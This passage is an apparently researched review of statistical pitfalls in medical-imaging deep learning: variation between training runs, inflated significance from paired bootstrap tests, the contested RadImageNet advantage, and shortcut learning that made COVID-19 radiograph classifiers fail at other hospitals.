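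Lockfisch and colleagues also tried requiring only 80% or 90% agreement. The ensembles then answered more cases but were less accurate. The increase was greatest in large ensembles, where a single disagreeing network would otherwise block an answer. On breast ultrasound, ensembles with the 80% rule did no better than the best single network, and sometimes did worse. No voting rule helps with errors that all the networks in an ensemble share, which include most of the errors on chest radiographs.

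### The seed compared with the training draw

The members of these ensembles all learned from the same images, so how much averaging would help with a small dataset depends on how much of the variation comes from the seed and how much from the draw of training images. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured both sources of variation for individual patients. They simulated patients with five characteristics and a known true risk, then trained each type of model 100 times with newly drawn training patients for every run, and 100 times with the same patients, changing only the seed.

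According to the abstract, changing the seed alone can cause variation comparable to resampling the entire training dataset. The detailed results support this only in part. The next table gives the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the central 95% of predicted risks for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | Training patients | New training patients | Only the seed changes |
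|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression, trained in random order | 500 | 24.0 | 8.3 |
| Logistic regression, trained in random order | 5,000 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 500 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 |

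With 5,000 training patients, the seed mattered about as much as the choice of training patients in one of the models, a logistic regression (a much simpler model than a neural network) trained on small batches in random order. With 500, the choice of patients mattered far more than the seed in every model. For the neural network, the squared widths suggest that the seed alone produced about 8% as much variance as new training patients did when there were 500 patients, and 36% as much when there were 5,000.

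Treatment decisions also varied more when the training patients changed than when only the seed changed. Miller and Blume calculated how often two runs put a patient on different sides of a treatment threshold of about 53%. Among patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, two runs of the neural network, each trained on 500 patients, disagreed on 40% when the training patients changed and on 6% when only the seed changed. Deciding by coin toss would produce 50% disagreement. For patients with a true risk below 20%, disagreement was close to zero in both conditions. All the models had similar average accuracy, between 72% and 74%.

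The researchers repeated the experiment with records of heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. Neural networks again gave much less consistent risk estimates than logistic regression. The estimates varied most for high-risk patients, who were well above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so many of them would have received the same treatment anyway. Inconsistent estimates therefore matter most for patients close to a threshold, and a clinic can't tell from the spread of the estimates alone how many patients that affects.

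These data were tables of patient characteristics rather than images, and the seed-only runs all used the same training set at each size, a weakness shared with the control experiment by Rokem and colleagues. If the proportions were similar for images, a large ensemble would help a clinic with little data only slightly. Assuming that the runs with new training patients also had new seeds, averaging out the seed's entire effect would narrow the neural network's range from 49 percentage points to about 47 with 500 training patients, and from 15 to 12 with 5,000.

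Bootstrapping gives a clinic some idea of how much the results depend on which training images were drawn, without new patients. The developer resamples the available images with replacement and trains one network on each resampled set. Lockfisch and colleagues consider this impractical for large networks, partly because of advice they cite to train at least 200 models. With 40 images and a frozen pre-trained network, training 200 new final layers would take little computing time. Each resampled set would contain only about 25 different images, so the networks would probably vary more than if each were trained on 40 new images. Bootstrapping also can't account for kinds of patient missing from the original 40 images.

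## When one training method is said to beat another

Most research papers make claims about training methods rather than about one finished network, for example that one kind of pre-training gives better classifiers than another. A good test set is enough to support a claim about a finished network, but a method's advantage also has to reappear when new networks are trained with both methods. To measure what can happen without this check, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, compared runs of the same method with each other. A standard statistical test found significant differences about three times as often as it should.

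### Comparing a method with itself

The researchers retrained three published ensembles for diagnosing cancer. They kept the training and test images the same, so the runs differed only in their starting weights, the random sampling of training images and the random alterations to those images. The test patients came from different hospitals than the training patients.

| Task | Training cases | Test cases | Runs | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across runs |
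|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 3,050 | 300 | 7 | 0.895 | 0.008 |
| Pancreatic cancer, CT | 242 | 361 | 7 | 0.903 | 0.012 |
| Lung nodules, CT | 5,282 | 602 | 10 | 0.913 | 0.005 |

These spreads are small partly because each run averaged five or 20 networks. The standard deviation for single networks inside the ensembles was between 0.010 and 0.024. The ensemble trained on the fewest images varied the most, but the size of the training set may not be the reason, because the three tasks also differ in many other ways.

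Bosma and colleagues then compared the ensembles for each task with a paired bootstrap, a common test of whether one classifier has a higher AUC than another. Both ensembles in every comparison came from the same method, so any significant result wrongly suggested a difference between methods. A sound test should give p below 0.05 in 5% of such comparisons. The paired bootstrap gave p below 0.05 in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%), below 0.01 in 12 (6.9%) and below 0.001 in three (1.7%).

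The 174 comparisons overlap a good deal because they involve only 24 ensembles. These form 87 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in both directions. Their 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, 10% to 20%, is too narrow because they calculated it as if the comparisons were independent. Comparisons of single networks gave nearly the same rate, 16% of 22,180, though these overlap too.

### Why the paired bootstrap misses differences between runs

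To test whether network A is better than network B, the paired bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw test patients at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original one.
2. Calculate the AUC of both networks on this set and subtract B's from A's.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the share of repetitions in which A did not come out ahead as the p-value.

The patients change in every repetition, but the two networks stay the same. The result therefore shows whether network A would beat network B on other patients like these. It can't show whether a new run of method A would beat a new run of method B. For two equally good methods, the difference in AUC varies by roughly

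Var(A − B) ≈ σ²(run of A) + σ²(run of B) + σ²(patients)

and the bootstrap estimates only the last term.

Suppose the true AUC of each method varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the choice of patients adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.012 to the difference between A and B. If A scores 0.020 higher than B, a bootstrap over patients accounts only for the 0.012 and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.048. Including the variation between runs of both methods raises the standard deviation to √(0.010² + 0.010² + 0.012²) = 0.0185 and the p-value to 0.14.

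The false-alarm rate can also be used to estimate how much the retrained ensembles really differed. A rate of 15% would arise if the differences in AUC had about 2.5 times the variance that the bootstrap allows for. That ratio also predicts p below 0.01 in about 7% of comparisons, close to the 6.9% observed. About 60% of the variance would then come from real differences between ensembles, compared with 5% in Jordan's fully trained networks for everyday pictures. The share may be higher partly because the test patients came from other hospitals.

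A larger test set makes this problem worse. With four times as many patients, the patient term in the example falls from 0.012 to 0.006, and the false-alarm rate rises from 14% to 26%. The statistical test becomes better at detecting a difference between two networks, which helps a clinic choose between them but provides little evidence about the training methods.

With little training data, the run terms can be larger than the patient term. If two methods are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is 0.06 and the patient term is 0.03, the bootstrap would show A as significantly better in 29% of comparisons and B in another 29%.

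### Shuffling runs instead of patients

A permutation test accounts for variation between runs because its data are the scores of several runs. In an invented example, four runs of method A have AUCs of 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.83, and four runs of method B have 0.86, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.81. The means are 0.870 and 0.835, a difference of 0.035. If the methods were equally good, any four of the eight scores would be equally likely to have come from A. There are 70 ways to choose four scores from eight, and five of them give A a mean at least 0.035 higher than B's, so the p-value is 5/70, or about 0.07.

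With one run per method, a permutation test can assign the results to the two methods in only two ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.5. With three runs each, there are 20 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. Bosma and colleagues recommend five to ten runs. In 30,000 simulated comparisons of equally good methods, with ten runs each, their permutation test gave p below 0.05 in 4.7% of cases.

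That simulation generated new patients for every run, whereas real studies usually test all runs on the same patients. The shuffled scores then cannot show how the comparison would turn out on different patients. They also reflect only the sources of randomness that the researchers varied, so a claim about small training sets requires a separate training draw for each run. If both methods learn from the same draws, as in the few-shot study with 20 draws, the researcher should swap the method labels only within each pair. Five pairs give 32 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

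Rankings in competitions have the same weakness as single comparisons. In PI-CAI, an international challenge for detecting prostate cancer on MRI, the five best scores were 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. When Bosma and colleagues retrained their own system for a very similar task, the same metric had a standard deviation of 0.013. They simulated retraining all five entries with that spread, and the winner won again in only 38% of simulations, compared with the 20% expected if all five were equally good. Even 38% may be too high, because they used the winning score as that team's long-run average, and winners have often had a lucky run.

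### The 24 runs behind RadImageNet

One influential claim is that pre-training on medical images works better than pre-training on photographs when the dataset is small. In *RadImageNet*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2022) collected 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images from 131,872 patients, pre-trained four networks on them, and compared these with the same networks pre-trained on ImageNet's photographs. RadImageNet pre-training gave the higher average AUC on all eight tasks, and the gain was largest on the smallest dataset, 349 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. The average AUC on that dataset was 0.85 (standard deviation 0.09) with RadImageNet and 0.76 (0.14) with ImageNet.

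Each average covers 24 runs with different settings. Mei and colleagues combined four network designs with three choices of which layers to train and two learning rates for each choice. The standard deviations therefore show how much the AUC depended on the settings. The researchers call the RadImageNet networks more stable, which is true across these settings, but they did not test stability across random seeds.

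An average over settings also includes settings that a sensible developer would reject. Training all layers consistently worked best, yet two thirds of the runs froze most or all of them. If poor settings reduce performance more with ImageNet weights than with the other source, the ImageNet average will be lower even when both sources perform equally well at their best settings.

The reported statistics also conflict. On 780 breast ultrasound images, the gain was 4.0 percentage points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 8.7, so the true gain could be zero. An interval that wide corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, but Mei and colleagues report p below 0.001. Three of their other intervals also include zero, including the one for pneumonia on chest radiographs (−0.2 to 4.0 points), yet all eight p-values are below 0.001. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional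 Transfer Learning Architectures*, point out that the intervals and p-values should not conflict if both come from DeLong's method, as Mei and colleagues state.

### What happened when others repeated the comparison

Changing the settings reversed the thyroid result. In *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) trained ResNet50, one of the four designs, first with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 30 passes through the data, as in the original study, and then with 0.00001 for up to 200 passes. They also tried using all 480 images in the thyroid collection. The table gives mean AUCs and standard deviations over five different splits of the data, called folds.

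| Thyroid images | Settings | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | original | 0.817 ± 0.055 | 0.854 ± 0.047 |
| 349 | slower and longer | 0.876 ± 0.041 | 0.859 ± 0.036 |
| 480 | original | 0.628 ± 0.069 | 0.643 ± 0.077 |
| 480 | slower and longer | 0.649 ± 0.072 | 0.627 ± 0.091 |

The choice of weights changed the AUC by less than 0.04 in every row, while including the other 131 images lowered it by about 0.2. All the gaps between the two sources of weights are smaller than the spread across folds. Juodelyte and colleagues found the highest AUC with ImageNet weights on six of seven datasets, including the Kermany chest radiographs (0.990 against 0.987). They attribute the disagreement with the original study to settings and design, and do not conclude that ImageNet is inherently better.

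Averaging over many settings can make the gap between two methods look larger than it is after tuning. *RadImageNet and ImageNet as Datasets for Transfer Learning* (Okazaki, Mine and colleagues, 2024) adapted the original grid of settings to 200 panoramic dental radiographs. RadImageNet had an average AUC of 0.68 and ImageNet 0.74, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. After the researchers tuned each network, the AUCs rose to between 0.86 and 0.94, and the average gap shrank to about 0.01. On 400 side-view radiographs of the head, the grid showed no clear difference.

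Frees and colleagues trained 176 networks with different settings on the breast and knee images, and pretraining on RadImageNet had a slight average advantage of 0.016 in AUC over ImageNet (p = 0.054). When they trained the most promising designs for longer, ImageNet had the higher AUC, with 0.997 against 0.959 for knee ligament tears and 0.964 against 0.889 for breast lesions. DeLong's test gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.048. But this test, like the paired bootstrap, treats both networks as fixed, and it compared only one selected network per pretraining dataset, on just 103 and 78 test images.

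RadImageNet contains knee MRI scans, and pretraining on it does seem to help with them when the network stays frozen. In *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only a simple classifier on top of frozen networks. With the same ResNet50 design, RadImageNet reached 0.955 for ligament tears and ImageNet reached 0.889. Juodelyte and colleagues found almost no difference on knee images with full fine-tuning, so training the whole network may make up for less suitable starting weights. Thyroid ultrasound does not fit this explanation, because RadImageNet contains those images too, yet Fang and colleagues found ImageNet ahead, by 0.752 to 0.684.

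Retinal OCT is another exception. RadImageNet contains no OCT scans, yet *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.969 with RadImageNet weights and 0.926 with ImageNet weights. Medical images were the better source for four of the 11 target datasets in that study. A real advantage may also not show up in AUC. *Source Matters* (2024) found similar AUCs for the two sources on test images like the training images, but networks pre-trained on ImageNet relied more on misleading cues.

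Only one of these re-examinations repeated every setting with different seeds. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (*ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, 2026) fine-tuned five network designs on chest CT, brain MRI and fracture radiographs, ten times for each combination. ImageNet weights gave the highest mean F1 in 12 of the 15 combinations of design and task. RadImageNet weights, available for three designs, did not come first in any of their nine combinations.

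With one of those designs, DenseNet121, RadImageNet failed in nine of ten runs on brain MRI. The mean F1 across all ten was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the nine failures had similar scores, the tenth run reached about 0.90. A researcher who trained only once would have had a one in ten chance of missing the problem. The cause may be technical, because Frees and colleagues also had trouble with one of the published RadImageNet networks and dropped it. All ten runs by Kršul and colleagues used the same training images, so even this study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for other small samples.

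### How many claims of superiority are doubtful

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 classification and segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than 80% claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. More than half of all papers did not report uncertainty, as *Confidence intervals uncovered* had already found for the segmentation papers. Of the classification papers that did report uncertainty, 12% gave confidence intervals.

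Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first. They could do this for 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The typical classification paper reported a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on 500 test images. They calculate that at least eight times as many images are needed to support such a gain.

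The estimate for classification depends on the share of images that both methods classify correctly, which papers rarely report. The researchers assumed 67%, the median in their own experiments. When both methods are more than about 84% accurate, the share must be higher than 67%, so they used the lowest possible value, which assumes that the two methods never misclassify the same image. Real networks share many errors, as Lockfisch and colleagues found on chest radiographs.

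For accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images, the assumption gives a 31% probability of a false claim, but the probability is about 10% if the better method shares nine tenths of its errors with the other. The 86% is therefore probably too high, although a typical gain would still be doubtful. Christodoulou and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with an assumed overlap of 83%, but that is still too low for methods above about 92% accuracy.

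The formula can also err in the other direction, because it accounts for the choice of test patients but not for variation between runs. A claim can therefore be rated as safe when the winning network simply had a lucky run. Reporting a confidence interval doesn't solve this, and the interval itself may be unreliable. André and colleagues compared several bootstrap methods in 2026 and found that the basic bootstrap usually did worst at producing intervals that contain the true value.

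### What repeated training costs

The main objection to repeated training is the amount of computation it requires. Bosma and colleagues had about 4,000 hours on a graphics processor, and one prostate or pancreas ensemble took about 180 hours to train. Comparing two such methods with ten runs each would take 3,600 hours, or 150 days on one processor. The researchers ask whether the added rigour justifies the environmental impact.

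This objection is much weaker for small datasets. Kršul and colleagues' runs took four to ten minutes on average, depending on the design, even though their datasets had up to 6,000 images. At that rate, ten runs of each of two methods would take one and a half to three and a half hours.

Researchers also often have enough runs to measure variation but use them for something else. Mei and colleagues trained 240 times for each small dataset, to cover 24 settings, two sources of weights and five folds. They could have used some of these runs to find a good setting for each source of weights and the rest to repeat training with that setting. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible and using several random splits instead of one fixed test set. Changing the seed, the training sample and the test patients together in every run takes no more training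 than changing the seed alone. Researchers then can't tell which change caused the variation, but they don't need to know that to compare two methods.

Researchers who cannot run each method even five times can make a narrower claim. Bosma and colleagues advise authors to consider which claims their experiments support. A single run of each method, tested on enough patients, can show that one trained network is better than another on that kind of patient, which is enough for a hospital choosing between the two.

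## COVID-19 chest radiograph classifiers and their failure outside the original data

Testing on more patients does not help if the test images share a flaw with the training images. This problem affected much of the work on COVID-19 radiograph classifiers in 2020. Laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and slow, while nearly every hospital had an X-ray machine, so many groups trained networks on a few hundred COVID-19 radiographs or fewer. They often reported AUCs or accuracies above 0.9. Later tests showed that such networks could score well by recognising which collection an image came from. Some did little better than guessing on radiographs from other hospitals.

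### A hundred radiographs and an AUC of 0.95

In *Finding COVID-19 from Chest X-rays using Deep Learning on a Small Dataset*, Hall, Paul and colleagues (2020) used 102 radiographs of COVID-19 patients from two public websites and 102 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained new final layers on a frozen ResNet-50 and reached an AUC of 0.95 in ten-fold cross-validation. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a narrow 95% interval of about 0.92 to 0.98, but this does not account for the two groups of images coming from different sources. Hall and colleagues called their work preliminary, and an earlier version had used pneumonia images of young children by mistake.

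All four researchers later helped to re-examine the approach. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 earlier papers, including the one by Hall and colleagues. Only one of the 15 had tested its network on images from a source not used in training, and it reported a specificity of 40% on those images.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed the field more systematically. They searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest radiographs or CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 415 looked relevant and 61 documented their methods well enough to be included. The reviewers judged that none of the models in those 61 papers had potential clinical use. They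 excluded another 258 papers after reading them in full, mostly because the descriptions were too incomplete for anyone to reproduce the work, so some of those models may have been better than their descriptions suggest.

Of the 61 papers, 45 had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients. Forty-seven tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data, and one of the others used a supposedly external test set that contained its training images. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 23 gave no confidence intervals for performance. Roberts and colleagues also warn about "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and release under a new name. A developer who combines two of these can end up with the same image in both training and test sets.

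### When the source gives away the diagnosis

The most damaging fault came from the way developers put their datasets together:

1. They took COVID-19 images from a new public repository, where doctors had uploaded cases from around the world.
2. They took images without COVID-19 from an older collection, because the new repository had few or none.
3. The two collections differed in scanners, contrast, file compression, lettering and patients' ages.
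4. These differences separated the two classes more easily than faint signs of disease did, so the network learned to rely on them.
5. The developers then split the combined images at random, so the test images had the same differences.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The size of the benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier ignores the lungs and gives every image from collection A a score of 1 and every other image a score of 0. If p₁ is the share of diseased test cases that come from A, and p₀ the share of cases without the disease that do, then

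AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀) / 2

The AUC would be 0.75 if A supplied 80% of the diseased cases and 30% of the non-diseased ones, and 1 if A supplied all the diseased cases and none of the non-diseased ones.

Patient age was one of the cruder differences between the COVID-19 images and the comparison images. Sixteen of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed used the Kermany pneumonia radiographs for comparison, often without mentioning that the patients were young children. COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a network could do well by telling adults from children.

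In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid most of the lungs by placing a black square over the centre of each radiograph, covering up to 69% of the image. They then fine-tuned a network to recognise which of four collections each image came from. The network distinguished the COVID-19 repository from the other three with AUCs of 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993. A COVID-19 classifier trained on the same collections could therefore have reached an AUC above 0.9 without using most of the lungs.

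### Why every run can make the same mistake

Repeating the training does not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut is in the data that all the runs share. As a simplification, the AUC of run i on test images from the same collections is

AUC(i) = AUC from signs of disease + gain from the shortcut + e(i)

where e(i) changes with the seed, the training draw and the sampled test images. The spread across runs measures only e(i). Suppose signs of disease alone would give an AUC of 0.70, the shortcut adds 0.27, and e(i) has a standard deviation of 0.01. After 30 runs, the mean is about 0.97 with a standard error of 0.002, which is precise but says little about how well the networks detect the disease.

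Drawing new training sets from the same collections does not help either. A network can learn that the source is irrelevant only if it sees COVID-19 images from the older collection or images without COVID-19 from the new one. If the collections contain no such images, no training set drawn from them will, whatever its size. Cross-validation and bootstrapping have the same limitation, and the members of an ensemble would agree because they would all rely on the same cue.

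Maguolo and Nanni trained 11 networks, each with a different part of the COVID-19 repository held out for testing, and calculated the AUCs from all 11 runs together. If one network had done no better than chance on a held-out part of typical size, the combined AUC would have been roughly 0.95 or lower. The combined AUCs were 0.987 and 0.993, so practically every network probably learned to recognise the source.

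A shortcut can make a method look more stable, because AUCs close to 1 have little room to vary. Tampu and colleagues found a similar effect when they split OCT slices by image instead of by patient.

### An earlier warning from 158,323 radiographs

The same error can occur with very large datasets. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on radiographs from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both places and on patients from Indiana. The three hospital systems supplied 158,323 radiographs in total.

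| Trained on | AUC, same source | AUC, the other training hospital | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower at the outside hospital in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital networks tested in Indiana, and these results are weak evidence that those networks transferred well. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the interval for the Mount Sinai network there runs from 0.674 to 0.838, so the comparison could have missed a substantial drop.

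The combined network's AUC of 0.931 is misleading. Its AUC was only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. At those rates, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set but only 20% of the other cases. A classifier using only the source of each radiograph would therefore have a calculated AUC of 0.86, and Zech and colleagues found 0.861 when they ranked patients by hospital alone. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs.

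To test whether this difference caused the problem, the researchers built training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of that fall is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases, but all four networks trained on unequal cohorts did worse there than the network trained on the balanced cohort.

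The risk remains even when all the images come from a single hospital. Another network classified portable radiographs from Mount Sinai as coming from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### COVID-19 networks at other hospitals

Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained on 233 COVID-19 radiographs from Germany and 283 pneumonia radiographs from the NIH. The AUC was 1.00 on 30 held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.38 on 947 images from other sources. Guessing would give 0.5, and the shortfall is too large to be explained by the choice of test patients. This can happen when a cue learned in training points to the opposite diagnosis in new images. For example, if the COVID-19 images had higher contrast than the others in training but lower contrast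 in the new sources, a network relying on contrast would rank many COVID-19 images below the others.

The researchers then took both classes from the same Spanish region, hoping to remove the differences between sources. The AUC was 0.96 on held-out images from that region and 0.63 on images from elsewhere. They had also cropped the images to the lungs, which removed most letters and arrows, so visible markings cannot be the only shortcut.

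In these external tests, each class still came from different collections, so cues to an image's source could have raised or lowered the external AUC as well. In their second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni tested COVID-19 detection against a collection that they had left out of training. Because the lungs were still hidden, a fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5, but the AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 depending on the collection. An external test is more informative when each hospital supplies patients both with and without the disease.

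The best-known investigation is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington. They recreated the published papers' approach and tested the networks on held-out images and on a second dataset that represented new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the held-out images, but accuracy fell by half on the second dataset, according to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). Networks trained on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region, also did worse elsewhere.

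The researchers used several methods to find out what the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect its score, sometimes highlighted the lungs but also text markers, image corners and the diaphragm. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two further tests. The researchers trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and the reverse, and the classifiers usually mislabelled the altered images. They also swapped the written text between a positive and a negative image, which confirmed that the classifiers depended on it. They audited hundreds of models, partly to account for the randomness of training, and found that changing the architecture made little difference. Testing on new data and altered images revealed the problem, whereas retraining alone would have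 reproduced it.

### What 200 training images can teach

In *Few-shot learning for COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Classification with Imbalanced Data*, Galán-Cuenca, Gallego and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers trained on very few images work on radiographs from the same collection and from other collections. They trained on 100 radiographs without COVID-19 and 1, 10, 50 or 100 with it, and repeated the draw of training images ten times. Their Siamese network is trained on pairs of images to tell whether both belong to the same class. It then classifies a new image by its distance to the training images.

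Two of the three datasets took their negative and COVID-19 images from different sources. One paired NIH negatives with COVID-19 images from a public GitHub repository, and the other paired PadChest negatives with COVID-19 images from BIMCV, a collection from the Valencia region. In the third, both classes came from BIMCV. The table shows macro-F1, in per cent, for networks trained from scratch on 100 images per class. The last row is calculated from the test-set sizes.

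| Training data | Tested on NIH + GitHub | Tested on PadChest + BIMCV | Tested on BIMCV only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH + GitHub | 74.8 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| PadChest + BIMCV | 45.8 | 81.8 | 53.0 |
| BIMCV only | 52.7 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
| Calling every image negative | 50.0 | 49.6 | 39.8 |

Training on more COVID-19 images helped mainly when the classifier was tested on the same dataset. As the number of these images rose from 1 to 100, the average macro-F1 rose from 46.2 to 70.5 on the same dataset, but only from 45.6 to 52.3 on the others. Testing only on the same dataset would therefore overstate how much labelling more images helps elsewhere.

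The clearest sign of a shortcut is in the second row of the table. The two BIMCV test sets appear to contain the same 82 COVID-19 images and differ only in the negatives. Networks trained on PadChest and BIMCV scored 81.8 when the negatives came from PadChest, but only 53.0 when they came from BIMCV. The different class mix does not explain the drop, because with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate the score would have been at least about 76. Radiographs of patients who tested negative during the pandemic may have looked more like COVID-19 radiographs than the PadChest ones did, which would explain some of the difference.

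When both classes came from BIMCV in training and testing, the networks scored 55.1, against about 49 for random guessing. Two hundred images were apparently too few to learn much about this task from scratch, and combining datasets had hidden this. The study's tables give only averages over the ten draws, so they do not show whether some draws gave much higher scores.

### More data, mixed sources and larger models

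One view is that poor early datasets caused these failures and that better data solve much of the problem. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence for this in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from several sources, and another on patients from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan. Each training set had between 25,000 and 30,000 images. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same months.

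| Training data | AUC, internal test | AUC, Wisconsin | AUC, Spain | AUC, multi-institution US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Size alone did not help the COVIDx network. The network with the less impressive internal result was much better everywhere else.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to find such shortcuts before training a classifier. They took normal radiographs from before the pandemic, changed the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. Although its training included no COVID-19 images, this network separated the two classes in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84. A similar network for contrast reached 0.81. On the three external collections in the table, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, so sharpness and contrast were little help in predicting the diagnosis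 there, though other shortcuts could still be present.

A model can transfer well to new data, but its AUC there is likely to be closer to 0.8 than to 1. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the training hospitals and 0.79 to 0.82 on three external datasets. At a fixed threshold, the model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases. *A Prospective Observational Study* (2021) followed a diagnostic tool in use across 12 US hospitals and reports a real-time AUC of about 0.70.

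Training on images from several sources has a less consistent effect. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than either single-hospital network, although the intervals overlap. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen, Hashir and colleagues found that a network trained on all their datasets beat almost all the others. They attribute this to its having trained on images from the same source as each test set, rather than to better performance on unfamiliar hospitals. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that adding images from CheXpert considerably lowered internal performance for four of nine diseases. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases, which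 matters more than the number of institutions.

Fine-tuning on local images is another option, but it can teach a network a new shortcut. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved accuracy on two unfamiliar sources by fine-tuning with 80 images from each. One source supplied only COVID-19 images and the other only pneumonia images, so the network may have learned to tell the sources apart. Cohen and colleagues advise against local fine-tuning because it probably adapts a network to local biases. That advice seems too broad for a hospital that has reliable labels and images of both classes from the same scanners, though it would still need to check for differences between departments.

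Larger pre-trained models have not removed the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and text. As an example of such a shortcut, the paper cites a pneumothorax network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Chest drains are a treatment for pneumothorax, so the network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

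AUC held up better in a recent external test, though other measures did not. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the large NIH collection to detect general chest findings. They tested both on radiographs from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, with the averages covering different findings at each site. The rise probably reflects cleaner labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

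The decision thresholds transferred much less well. With thresholds set on NIH data, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases and the transformer detected none. The convolutional network's AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82.

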